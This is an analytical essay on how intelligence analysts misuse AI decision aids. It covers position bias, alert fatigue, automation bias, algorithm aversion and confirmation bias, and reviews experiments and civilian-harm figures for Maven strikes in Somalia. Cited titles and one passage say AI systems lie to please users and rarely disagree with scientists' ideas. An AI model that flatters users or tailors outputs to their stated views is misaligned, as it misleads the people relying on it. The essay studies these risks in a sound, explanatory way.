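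A cancer that the software leaves unmarked is still on the image in front of the radiologist, but an important item that Judith's dashboard doesn't highlight may be out of her view on the second page of a list.

### Position in a list

Users click more on items near the top of a list, even when later items are just as relevant. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), an article on software that recommends reports to intelligence analysts, calls this position bias but gives no figures for analysts.

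Suppose Judith reads her fifty reports from the top, and after each one there is a 5% chance that she stops because the phone rings, a meeting starts or she feels that she has the picture. The chance that she reaches the report in position $k$ is

$$P(\text{reaches } k) = 0.95^{\,k-1}$$

The chance that the analyst reads a report is 63% for the tenth in the list, 29% for the 25th and 8% for the last. On average she reads about 18 of the 50. If the two listed reports about the unfamiliar plot are in positions 40 and 45, the chance that she reads either is about 14%.

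If the ranking learns from clicks, a report's position also affects what other analysts see. Say two reports are equally relevant, and 60 of 100 analysts open the one in first place while 30 open the one in fifth place. Software that only counts clicks will rate the top report as twice as relevant and keep it there. In experiments with music recommendations, this kind of loop turned initially random rankings into large differences in popularity. According to the 2023 article, a whole community of analysts could come to prefer one report or topic in the same way.

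A known remedy for this problem is to estimate how often users would click on an item regardless of its position. Suppose analysts look at the first place 60% of the time and at the fifth 30% of the time. Dividing clicks by those rates gives a score of 100 to both a report with 60 clicks in first place and one with 30 clicks in fifth. To learn the rates, the software has to swap some items at random occasionally, which deliberately gives analysts a slightly worse list. Warning centres may be reluctant to accept this. The correction also does nothing for a report so far down that nobody opens it, since zero clicks divided by any rate is still zero.

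### Opening the sources behind a summary

Drill-down is supposed to be the safeguard when a summary leaves something out, so an agency ought to know how often its analysts use it. The click log records this, and a count of opened sources would be a much better guide to how much analysts check than throughput figures like Maven's.

Analysts probably drill down at a low rate. Commercial recommendation systems often let users adjust what they see, but few people use the controls, according to the 2023 article. Drilling down also takes effort, and it seldom turns up anything that changes an analyst's mind. If one in fifty of the cables behind a summary would change Judith's mind, she has to open 35 of them to have an even chance of finding one. At a minute each, that takes over half an hour, and nearly all the cables will confirm what she already knew. Each of these lowers her expectancy a little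 further, and she may well give up the habit before it has helped her.

Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* describes the same drift among doctors. It warns that users can become less and less critical of a technology that works well in routine use, particularly if failures are rare or go unreported. A better summariser would therefore tend to reduce drill-down, which is reasonable up to a point because checking would find fewer errors. But Judith can't see the improvement or its limits, so she would probably stop checking the unfamiliar material along with the familiar.

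A high drill-down rate could also mislead an agency. An analyst who opens only the sources behind the red ports is checking the dashboard's alerts, but not whether it missed problems at other ports.

### Repeated false alarms

Security analysts who monitor computer networks for break-ins can get hundreds of alerts a day, most of them false because real attacks are rare. Alert fatigue means ignoring alerts because too many earlier ones were wrong. Health Education England lists it among the biases of clinicians who work with AI, and says it often occurs where people make many decisions, as in an emergency department. Its account draws on interviews and published research and includes no measurements of security analysts, but they work in very similar conditions.

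Imagine a new analyst whose first alerts all turn out to be false. A standard rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next alert is real at

$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

after $n$ false ones in a row. She starts at 50%. After eight false alarms she is at 10%, and after 43 at 2.2%. If one alert in 44 is real, her estimate is then almost exactly right, so her low expectations are no error.

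An analyst may still be wrong to ignore the alerts. Checking one is worthwhile as long as an undetected break-in would do more harm than losing the time 44 checks take. At ten minutes a check, that is a little over seven hours, and a serious break-in does far more harm than that. But checking 200 alerts a day would take 33 hours, and she can check only 48 in an eight-hour shift. She has to ignore the other 152, however diligent she is. If she chooses at random, she will catch about one of the four or five real alerts in a typical day.

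In SEEV terms, the alert keeps its salience, so the analyst still looks at the red box. But she has less expectancy of finding new information in the log file behind it, so she closes the box without opening the file. The system may record the alert as dealt with.

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) found in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* that false alarms can also damage the search itself. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland, which contained up to eight tanks each. Software put a tank icon above the targets with 25% to 100% accuracy. Its errors were misses for one group, so some tanks had no icon, and false alarms for the other, so every tank had an icon but some houses did too.

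Participants in the false-alarm group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank, even though every tank had an icon above it. Even with only a few false icons, they missed more tanks than they did without the software. They also clicked on more houses, which suggests that they had not stopped believing the icons. They spent less time on each picture as the number of false icons grew, and Monfort and colleagues suggest that they gave up. The group whose software missed tanks searched for longer, reported that the search was more draining, and never did worse than they had without the software.

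Students and people paid three dollars online have less reason to persevere than a soldier or a security analyst. But their session lasted little more than half an hour, while a security analyst faces false alarms for years. The two groups also reported similar trust in the software, so asking users whether they trust their alerts may not reveal the damage.

### When cues help overall

In Monfort's experiment, missing marks did no harm to people looking for tanks, while in Yeh's, marks on tanks made people miss a nuclear device. The results probably differ because of what the participants expected. Everyone in Monfort's experiment was looking for tanks, and the people whose software missed some had practised with it and could make up for the misses by searching longer. In Yeh's, the unmarked object was a different and rarer kind. A dashboard that misses some smuggling reports may therefore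 do Judith little harm if she knows that it does and is looking for smuggling anyway.

One can put the balance into a rough formula. Let $m$ be the share of real targets that the software marks. Let $G$ be the rise in the analyst's detection rate for marked targets compared with working unaided, and $L$ the fall in her detection rate for unmarked ones. If missing an unmarked target costs $k$ times as much as missing a marked one, the cues are worth having when

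$$m\,G > (1-m)\,k\,L$$

$L$ is the 19 percentage points by which detection of the nuclear device fell. $G$ is assumed to be 15 points, because Yeh's participants already found nearly all the expected targets. If all misses are equally harmful, the cues do more good than harm once the software marks more than 56% of the targets. If an unmarked miss is ten times as harmful, the software has to mark 93%, and if it is a hundred times as harmful, 99%. An unmarked miss could easily do more harm, since the plots that the software fails to recognise may also be the ones nobody has prepared for. Judith's filter keeps 90% of relevant reports. Even if the map then marked every one of them, it would meet the 56% threshold but not the 93% one.

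The formula leaves out false marks, which reduce $G$ and could make it negative, as they did for the people who clicked on houses. It also leaves out the hours that the marks save Judith. If she spent some of them on unmarked material, $L$ could shrink to nothing or turn into a gain. $L$ isn't fixed either, because people tend to rely more on an aid that is usually right. Monfort and colleagues cite research suggesting that the more support an automated system gives, the greater the risk when it fails. If an agency raises $m$ from 90% to 95% and $L$ doubles as a result, the agency barely reduces its total loss on unmarked material.

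## Automation bias: accepting what the system says or missing what it does not

It is sensible for an analyst to rely more on a better system, but relying on it more than the evidence supports is automation bias. Analysts usually develop this bias through small decisions about how to spend their time, each of which seems reasonable when they make it.

### How checking declines

Suppose Judith needs ten minutes to check a red score against its reports, and a warning based on a wrong score wastes three hours of a port's time. If she values the port's time as much as her own, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above one in 18. She knows nothing about the scores at first, so she checks them all. After 17 correct scores in a row, she uses the rule of succession from the alert example to estimate a one in 19 chance that the next one is wrong, so she stops checking.

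Seventeen scores is a short record. A system that is wrong 10% of the time would still have a 17% chance of producing 17 correct scores in a row. Once Judith stops checking, she also stops finding errors. If she assumes the unchecked scores were right, her estimate of the error rate keeps falling, and after 100 scores she puts it at 1%, even though she checked only 17.

The score also becomes the starting point for her own thinking. On its own, the liaison officer's e-mail about the unlit boats might have led her to rate the southern port at 60. If she sees the score of 12 first and moves only halfway from there to 60, she ends up at 36, which may not be high enough to make her pick up the phone.

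People also tend to work less hard when they share a task. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Skitka, cites an experiment in which groups of three watched for brief flashes on a screen and made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An analyst who thinks of the dashboard as a colleague may watch the south less because the software is monitoring it too. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), people may also defer to a computer as an authority because they think it is smarter than they are.

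### When following an imperfect system is rational

Suppose Judith judges ports correctly 80% of the time and the system does 90% of the time, and she can't tell which cases it gets wrong. The best she can do is follow it every time. She will then be wrong in one case out of ten without any bias, so a wrong judgment that matches a wrong score is weak evidence of automation bias by itself.

Her position changes when she has evidence the system lacked. Say that one in 1,000 ports with a green score is really in danger, and that the e-mail about the boats is 30 times as likely to arrive if somebody is planning an attack as if nobody is. The software has never processed the e-mail. The odds of an attack become

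$$\frac{1}{999} \times 30 \approx 0.03$$

or a probability of about 3%. Judith would not be justified in closing the port, but a call to the harbour master costs almost nothing. If she still treats the risk as one in 1,000, her automation bias is the gap between 0.1% and 3%.

Analysts can rarely calculate this gap in practice because nobody knows the likelihoods. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving participants a second source of information that is always right and telling them so. Anyone who follows the automated output when it contradicts that source has given the output too much weight.

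### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. Eighty students flew a simple simulated plane. They kept a circle on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the plane passed a marker on a map, and responded when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

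There were 100 events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students with the aid made omission errors on 41% of the six unprompted events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Commission errors were more common, with aided students following 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one aided student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them.

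According to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it. Skitka's NASA report, which gives the same error rates in more detail, shows that this was not true of the whole task. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The last figure for students without the aid is the total minus their other scores.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
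| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve faulty ones. The aid was therefore worth having if all errors were equally harmful, but not if an error on a faulty event did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one, as it easily could in warning work. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the net gain would have disappeared once about 20% of the events were faulty. The comparison in the third row is slightly unfair to the aid, because a student who never receives a wrong instruction can't follow one.

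On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain these errors. They could therefore have sincerely told an interviewer that they didn't trust it very much.

Students tended to make more errors if they believed that the aid made their own responses more accurate or that it let them off-load responsibility for the task. Both beliefs correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and at around 0.6 with commission errors. Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka describes this result the other way round, as if the students with the most faith in the aid had erred least. But her measure was the estimated share of failures, so the negative correlation indicates that the students with the least faith erred least. The students answered the questionnaire after the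 flights, and those who had just made several errors by following the aid may have given answers that helped explain their mistakes.

A second experiment in the NASA report tested whether another person would help. Skitka and her collaborators had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, with the same six chances for each kind of error. They also varied the training and showed half the crews the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, fewer than in the first experiment but still a lot. The second crew member, the training and the prompt made no significant difference to omission errors, and only the training affected commission errors. The co-pilots were not ideal monitors because they also had arithmetic problems to solve, but a supervisor who reviews Judith's work between meetings has divided attention too.

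### Pilots and radiologists

Students who take part for course credit have little reason to care about a simulated flight. Aviation Today describes a test of professional pilots, who flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them before the flight that a real engine fire would also show on five other indicators. The alerting system then falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they wrote afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

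The trial had no comparison group of pilots without the alert. A pilot might also shut down a healthy engine as a precaution, since a four-engined plane can fly on three, but that would not explain why the pilots said they would have done something else.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when airline pilots described their decisions in a similar simulation, they were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. An analyst may likewise be convinced that she saw reports corroborating a red score when she did not. If her agency asks her to write down her reasons afterwards, she may sincerely describe checks she never made.

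In the same experiment, making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they performed, but pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The second result is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A policy stating that the analyst remains responsible for the judgment is much closer to the imposed accountability, which had no significant effect.

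Experience gives some protection, at least in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggested readings of mammograms, some of them wrong. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them, as one would expect if expertise gives people something to compare a suggestion with. In one of Mosier's studies, however, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. They may have learned from thousands of uneventful flights that a silent system means nothing is wrong. If both findings hold for analysts, Judith's years on the coast would help her recognise that a score of 87 is absurd, but might make her less likely to look at a port with a score of 12.

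### An explanation based on attention

Researchers used to study complacency (monitoring an automated system less closely than one should) separately from bias in decisions made with the system's help. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model centered on attention.

In their account, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention. The students in the simulator had to control a joystick constantly, so checking the gauges less often was a natural way to save effort. Complacency occurs in both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Practice could even make it worse if the system works in nearly every session.

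The model fits an analyst's day quite well. Judith has calls to return, a briefing at four and a summary that changes every hour. The dashboard is the only part of her job that seems to run without her. She might check the southern ports on a quiet day.

Later laboratory work on commission errors distinguished three cases. People may never look at the information that would contradict the output, look at it without taking it in, or take it in and discount it. For example, Judith might never open the bombing story behind the score of 87. She might read it without noticing that it was two years old, or notice the date and decide that the software must have had some reason to count the story.

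A click log reveals only the first of these. In the second case, the log would show that Judith opened her sources, so she would look diligent. The airline pilots' false memories are at least consistent with this kind of inattentive looking, since people tend to fill in what they did not properly see with what they expected to see.

The distinctions matter more with language models than with engine alarms, because a false sentence in a summary is usually plausible and often close to the truth, while a false fire warning contradicts five instruments. Judith could open the right cable, read it quickly, and see enough of the summary's words to feel satisfied that the summary was accurate.

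### Cadets and civilians

Military analysts might be more prone to automation bias than other people because they work faster, or less prone because they train for decisions with serious consequences. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested both ideas in *What is Human in Judgment?* by comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

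Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a plane belonged to their own side or the enemy's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, each person judged five easier planes and then five harder ones. In most rounds, participants received a recommendation after their first answer and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

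In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice, cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public did so 9.0% of the time. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups.

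The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often on advice from a well-tested source (8.5% against 4.6%), whether it was a person or an AI. Among the public, testing made almost no difference (11.7% against 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues lean toward crediting military training for this difference, though they say their design can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with. They got 77% of the practice planes right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, so some of the public's errors may have been reasonable reliance. A gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice planes are a rough measure of skill.

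The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after language models had spread widely and made many people familiar with confidently stated mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying a plane requires no knowledge of technology. They are right about the identification, but the experiment measured how people responded to AI advice, and attitudes to that advice could easily have changed in three years. A public sample from 2025 would settle whether the timing mattered.

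The experiment also measured only commission errors. Participants always answered before they received any advice, so nobody could miss a plane because a system had failed to flag it. The results therefore don't show how cadets would respond to a green map. Answering first also made the test easier than Judith's job, because she sees the score before she has formed a view.

### Algorithm aversion

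People can also trust a system too little. Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" of automation, and called overreliance "misuse". Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

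An agency that tries to reduce only automation bias can easily increase its total errors. Suppose a system scores 1,000 ports and gets 950 right. Its analysts accept 96% of the right scores and 60% of the wrong ones, so they make 38 errors of aversion (rejecting a right score) and 30 of automation bias (accepting a wrong one). A warning campaign then makes them more suspicious of all scores, and they accept only 86% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Errors of automation bias fall from 30 to 15, but errors of aversion rise from 38 to 133. The campaign is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong score does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

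According to Kahn and colleagues, aversion was far more common than automation bias in their experiment. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 45.1%. If that were right, military training would have reduced automation bias but not the much more common problem of aversion.

These two figures are probably much too high. The researchers counted 516 such rounds for the cadets. But the 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and an AI gave the advice in about four ninths of them, or 524. The count therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the answer would have been counted as rejecting the advice. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds,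 so 44.4% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It is much more likely that most of them already had the right answer.

Calling it aversion is also doubtful because the task had two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Participants would have done best to ignore it completely. They couldn't have known this, especially when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but any weight they gave the advice was too much given its accuracy.

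Real aversion is easier to show when the system is clearly better than the person and the person still overrules it. That requires knowing how accurate both are, and most agencies don't. If Judith overrules a score, her supervisor can't tell aversion from good judgment until somebody finds out what was happening at the port.

### What predicts over-reliance and under-reliance

The system's past accuracy is one of the better predictors of automation bias. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate aid can still be the safer choice for an agency, even if users are more likely to accept each error it makes. Suppose an aid is wrong 10% of the time and its users follow half of its errors, so they are misled in 5%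 of cases. If a better aid is wrong 2% of the time and its users follow 90% of its errors, they are misled in only 1.8% of cases.

Failures probably change reliance faster than successes do. In one laboratory study, the aid's errors affected participants more than a period when it had worked well. An analyst could therefore move from one bias to the other in a single morning. After the two-year-old bombing story embarrasses Judith, she may dismiss the next three red scores, including a correct one.

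Workload, trust and the risk involved also influence how much people rely on automation. But Parasuraman and Riley warned that these factors interact and that people differ widely, which makes any one person's reliance hard to predict. Averages can hide these differences. In the flight simulator, students with the same instructions and aid made between zero and six commission errors.

Knowledge about AI seems to reduce automation bias, though perhaps not at every level of knowledge. An earlier survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024) with 9,000 adults found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If that pattern holds, the riskiest users would be those who have taken only a short course. In the comparison with cadets, however, AI background did not significantly predict automation bias once the researchers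 controlled for group membership. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the second sample was much smaller and covered a narrow range of ages and education.

Explanations are a limited safeguard against automation bias. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that the most effective designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people with little background in AI. An explanation such as "high score because of forty matching reports" would have made Judith's first mistake easier to make.

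Past performance is a less reliable guide to language models than to older aids. A fuel gauge that reads correctly in the morning will probably read correctly in the afternoon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", because they can solve expert-level science problems and still make mistakes counting the objects in an image. People tend to assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do an easy one. If Judith has watched a model translate a difficult dialect perfectly, she may not think to check its count of the boats in an image.

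### Operators' accounts and strikes in Somalia

The public evidence on automation bias in the Maven Smart System consists of a few operators' accounts and some counts of airstrikes. The artillery targeter who told Manson that he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" described behavior much like that of the students who followed all six wrong instructions. His account is valuable because he noticed the behavior himself. But if nearly every suggestion was correct and he had no better information, accepting them may have been reasonable. Nobody has published how many of the suggestions he accepted were wrong, or what else was on his screen. Journalists are also more likely to report an admission like his than a week of careful checking.

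A strike in Syria shows how hard it is to assign blame even when the facts are fairly detailed. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), most surveillance was on the compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

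The software seems to have correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is correct, the fatal error was treating the vehicle as a threat, but Shabibi does not establish whether that judgment came from the software or from people. The commander showed automation bias if he gave the detection more weight than his other evidence justified, but not if he judged the vehicle as he would have judged one spotted by a drone operator. The detection may also have caused harm simply by drawing attention to men whom nobody would otherwise have noticed.

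The figures from Somalia cover many more strikes. Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, as Manson reported. Shabibi compared the two years on either side, using records kept by Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
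|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. The reported shares imply that about 9 of the first 64 strikes and at least 31 of the next 153 harmed civilians. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

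Maven could be responsible for some of the extra strikes, since it is designed to find more targets. But the US government also changed its rules that year. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! removed a requirement of near certainty before a strike. Oladipo (2026) reports in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the Pentagon also let lower-level commanders approve strikes and relaxed the standard of certainty about civilian casualties. Looser rules would likely lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike even without the software.

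The new rules took effect nine months before Maven began, so the "before" period mixes fifteen months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Comparing those nine months with the first nine months of Maven would be more informative, although it would involve even fewer strikes. A comparison with a similar country that made the same rule change but did not use Maven would be better still, but there may not be one.

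Shabibi acknowledges the other factors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's part in civilian harm across enough cases for firm conclusions. His figures count against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia visibly safer, although it might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. Even proof that Maven increased deaths would not prove automation bias. The software could have supplied wrong targets that no operator had the means to check, or correct targets that commanders attacked despite the civilians nearby. To distinguish automation bias from these explanations, an investigator would need to know what the software displayed for each strike, what other evidence the operator had, and how long the operator had to look at it.

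## Confirmation bias: how the analyst's view and the system's output reinforce each other

With paper reports, Judith's theory about smugglers in the north could affect which ones she read and how she read them, but not which ones she received. A dashboard selects material based on the questions she types and ranks reports higher because she opened similar ones, and its language model may adapt what it writes to opinions she has stated. When the output then supports her theory, it may partly reflect her own opinion.

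### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how far this can mislead her. In its odds form, the odds on a hypothesis after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

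Suppose Judith thinks there is a 50% chance that a northern gang is planning an attack, so the odds are 1. A customs officer reports that the gang has rented a warehouse beside the port, which the gang is four times as likely to do if it is planning an attack as if it isn't. The odds rise to 4, or a probability of 80%. An hour later, the dashboard's summary includes the phrase "preparations near a northern port". The language model based that phrase on the customs report alone, but Judith takes it for a second source and multiplies by four again. The odds reach 16, and she is now 94% sure.

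The summary should have left her at 80%. Once she has read the report, the summary $S$ is equally likely whether or not the gang is planning anything, so its likelihood ratio is 1:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E, H)}{P(S \mid E, \neg H)} = 1$$

In a real summary, the same sentence might also draw on two reports that Judith hasn't read, and then it deserves some extra weight. She can't tell how much without opening the sources.

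Double counting also weakens the effect of later evidence. If a police note points the other way with a ratio of one quarter, it should cancel the customs report and return Judith to 50%. Because she counted the customs report twice, the note only brings her down to 80%.

Her own writing can reinforce her view in the same way. On Monday she files an assessment that names smugglers as the main threat, and the centre adds it to the archive. On Thursday the summary mentions "recent assessments of a smuggling threat", which she takes as confirmation from someone else. A platform that handles both the writing and the analysis of reports, as Maven now does for some Marine Corps reports, makes this loop easier to create unless the software tracks who wrote what.

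### Questions worded to fit a theory

Judith asks the software, "What evidence is there that smugglers in the north are preparing an attack?" It finds eleven reports, which is weak evidence because an archive that grows by 10,000 reports a day contains some support for almost any theory. Suppose a search like hers finds at least ten reports 99% of the time when there is a plot and 90% of the time when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so finding ten or more reports should raise her estimate of the chance of a plot from 50% to only 52%. She could learn more by asking how many reports the same search returns in an ordinary week, or by running it for the south.

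The bias here comes from combining a one-sided question with software that matches results to the question as worded. The software worked correctly, since a search engine that ignored the analyst's question would be useless.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested this combination in 21 studies on subjects such as caffeine, nuclear energy, crime rates and bitcoin, using Google, ChatGPT and other search tools. People tended to choose search terms that reflected their existing beliefs. Those terms produced narrow results, which limited how much people changed their minds. Prompting users to correct for this themselves did little, but people updated their beliefs more when the researchers modified a search engine and a chatbot to give broader results.

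That last result suggests that many participants were willing to change their minds but never saw a reason to, whereas many accounts of confirmation bias describe people who see contrary evidence and reject it. Broader results might help Judith less, because she has been briefing her managers on smugglers for months and has more of her professional reputation at stake than most people do on the subject of caffeine. Analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst compares the evidence with several explanations at once, offers some protection, but only if the analyst also searches for evidence on each explanation.

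### Accepting the outputs that agree

Even after a broad search, Judith must decide how much to believe each result. Selective adherence means following automated advice more readily when it fits a view one already holds. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In one experiment with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the problem was apparently not specific to software.

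The pattern did not appear in their next study, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because a scandal had just broken over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the effect could also be weaker than the earlier study made it look. A stereotype about a group also differs somewhat from an analyst's theory about smugglers, which may be built on years of good reports.

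*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar pattern among scientists, who rated AI-generated ideas that resembled their own work as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. This could be bias or expertise, since scientists have often learned which ideas work in their field and chosen to work on those. A regression of ratings on similarity can't separate the two. A supervisor would have the same difficulty telling whether Judith is biased, since she may find reports on smugglers convincing partly because she knows the smugglers.

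Even a modest asymmetry can have a large effect. Suppose ten independent reports arrive, five that favour Judith's theory with a ratio of 4 and five that count against it with a ratio of one quarter. They cancel out, and she should stay at 50%. But if she gives the favourable reports full weight and treats each unfavourable one as having a ratio of only one half, her odds become

$$4^5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 32$$

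and she is 97% sure of a theory that the evidence doesn't support at all.

Surprising reports are more often wrong, but Judith's prior odds already account for that, so it doesn't justify the discount. If she also lowers the likelihood ratio because a report surprises her, she counts her prior opinion twice, much as she counted the customs report twice. The ratio should depend on the source's record and on how the source got the information. Dashboards make this error easy to commit and to excuse because every score and summary has known defects, and Judith can cite them against results she dislikes and ignore them otherwise.

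People may also favour an adviser that has agreed with them before. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from three AI advisers and later chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what they would recommend. Between the two stages, preferences shifted towards the advisers that had recommended the decision the participant's own values favoured. Choosing an adviser this way is sensible for questions of value, but for a question of fact, such as whether anyone is planning an attack, it can keep an analyst from being corrected. The second stage also let participants decline AI help, which the researchers note may have influenced the preferences they measured.

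Analysts who reject the software's recommendation may still keep most of what it wrote. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts tickets for analysts in a security operations centre, where staff investigate alerts about possible break-ins. Analysts who struck out the companion's recommendation still reused a median of 94.2% of its draft, compared with 97.2% for those who kept the recommendation. Those who struck it out made their own decision while still working from the software's selection and description of the facts.

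The same analysts were also more decisive than the companion. Of the 40 alerts it labeled uncertain, they closed 26 as benign and left only 12 uncertain. This may be confirmation bias, if the analysts expected alerts to be harmless and so read ambiguous ones as harmless. But most alerts are harmless, so the analysts may have been using the base rate correctly. One would need to know what happened in those 26 cases to tell.

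### Rankings that learn from clicks

The two routes so far depend on what Judith asks and believes today. A ranking that learns from clicks also reflects her past behaviour. Analysts tend to click on whatever is at the top, which is a problem even when they have no opinion. If they have a theory, it also biases their clicks consistently in one direction.

Imagine that Judith's list starts with 25 northern and 25 southern reports, all equally important. She opens 60% of the northern ones and 40% of the southern ones. Each night the software resets the two shares in proportion to the clicks, so the ratio of northern to southern reports grows by half:

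$$\frac{n_{t+1}}{s_{t+1}} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{n_t}{s_t}$$

The next day she has 30 northern reports and 20 southern ones. After five days she has 44 and 6, and after ten days 49 and 1. If she then began to prefer southern reports just as strongly, it would take another ten days to get back to an even split.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with Judith's preference in place of the likelihood ratio. The software in effect treats her interest as evidence of importance, which is often reasonable because a good analyst's interest is some evidence. But when she then reads the long northern list as evidence about the coast, she counts her interest twice.

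A click is also a poor measure of belief. Judith may open a smuggling report because she doubts it and wants to see the source. The software counts that click the same as any other, so checking her theory carefully would bring her more reports about smuggling and fewer about anything else.

The example exaggerates how fast this happens. Working systems usually favour fresh items and may reserve places for different subjects, and the southern reports would still be among the 800. The clearest experiment on this kind of feedback concerns music. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts, while others were split into eight groups and saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded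 each song. Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and the choice of popular songs harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

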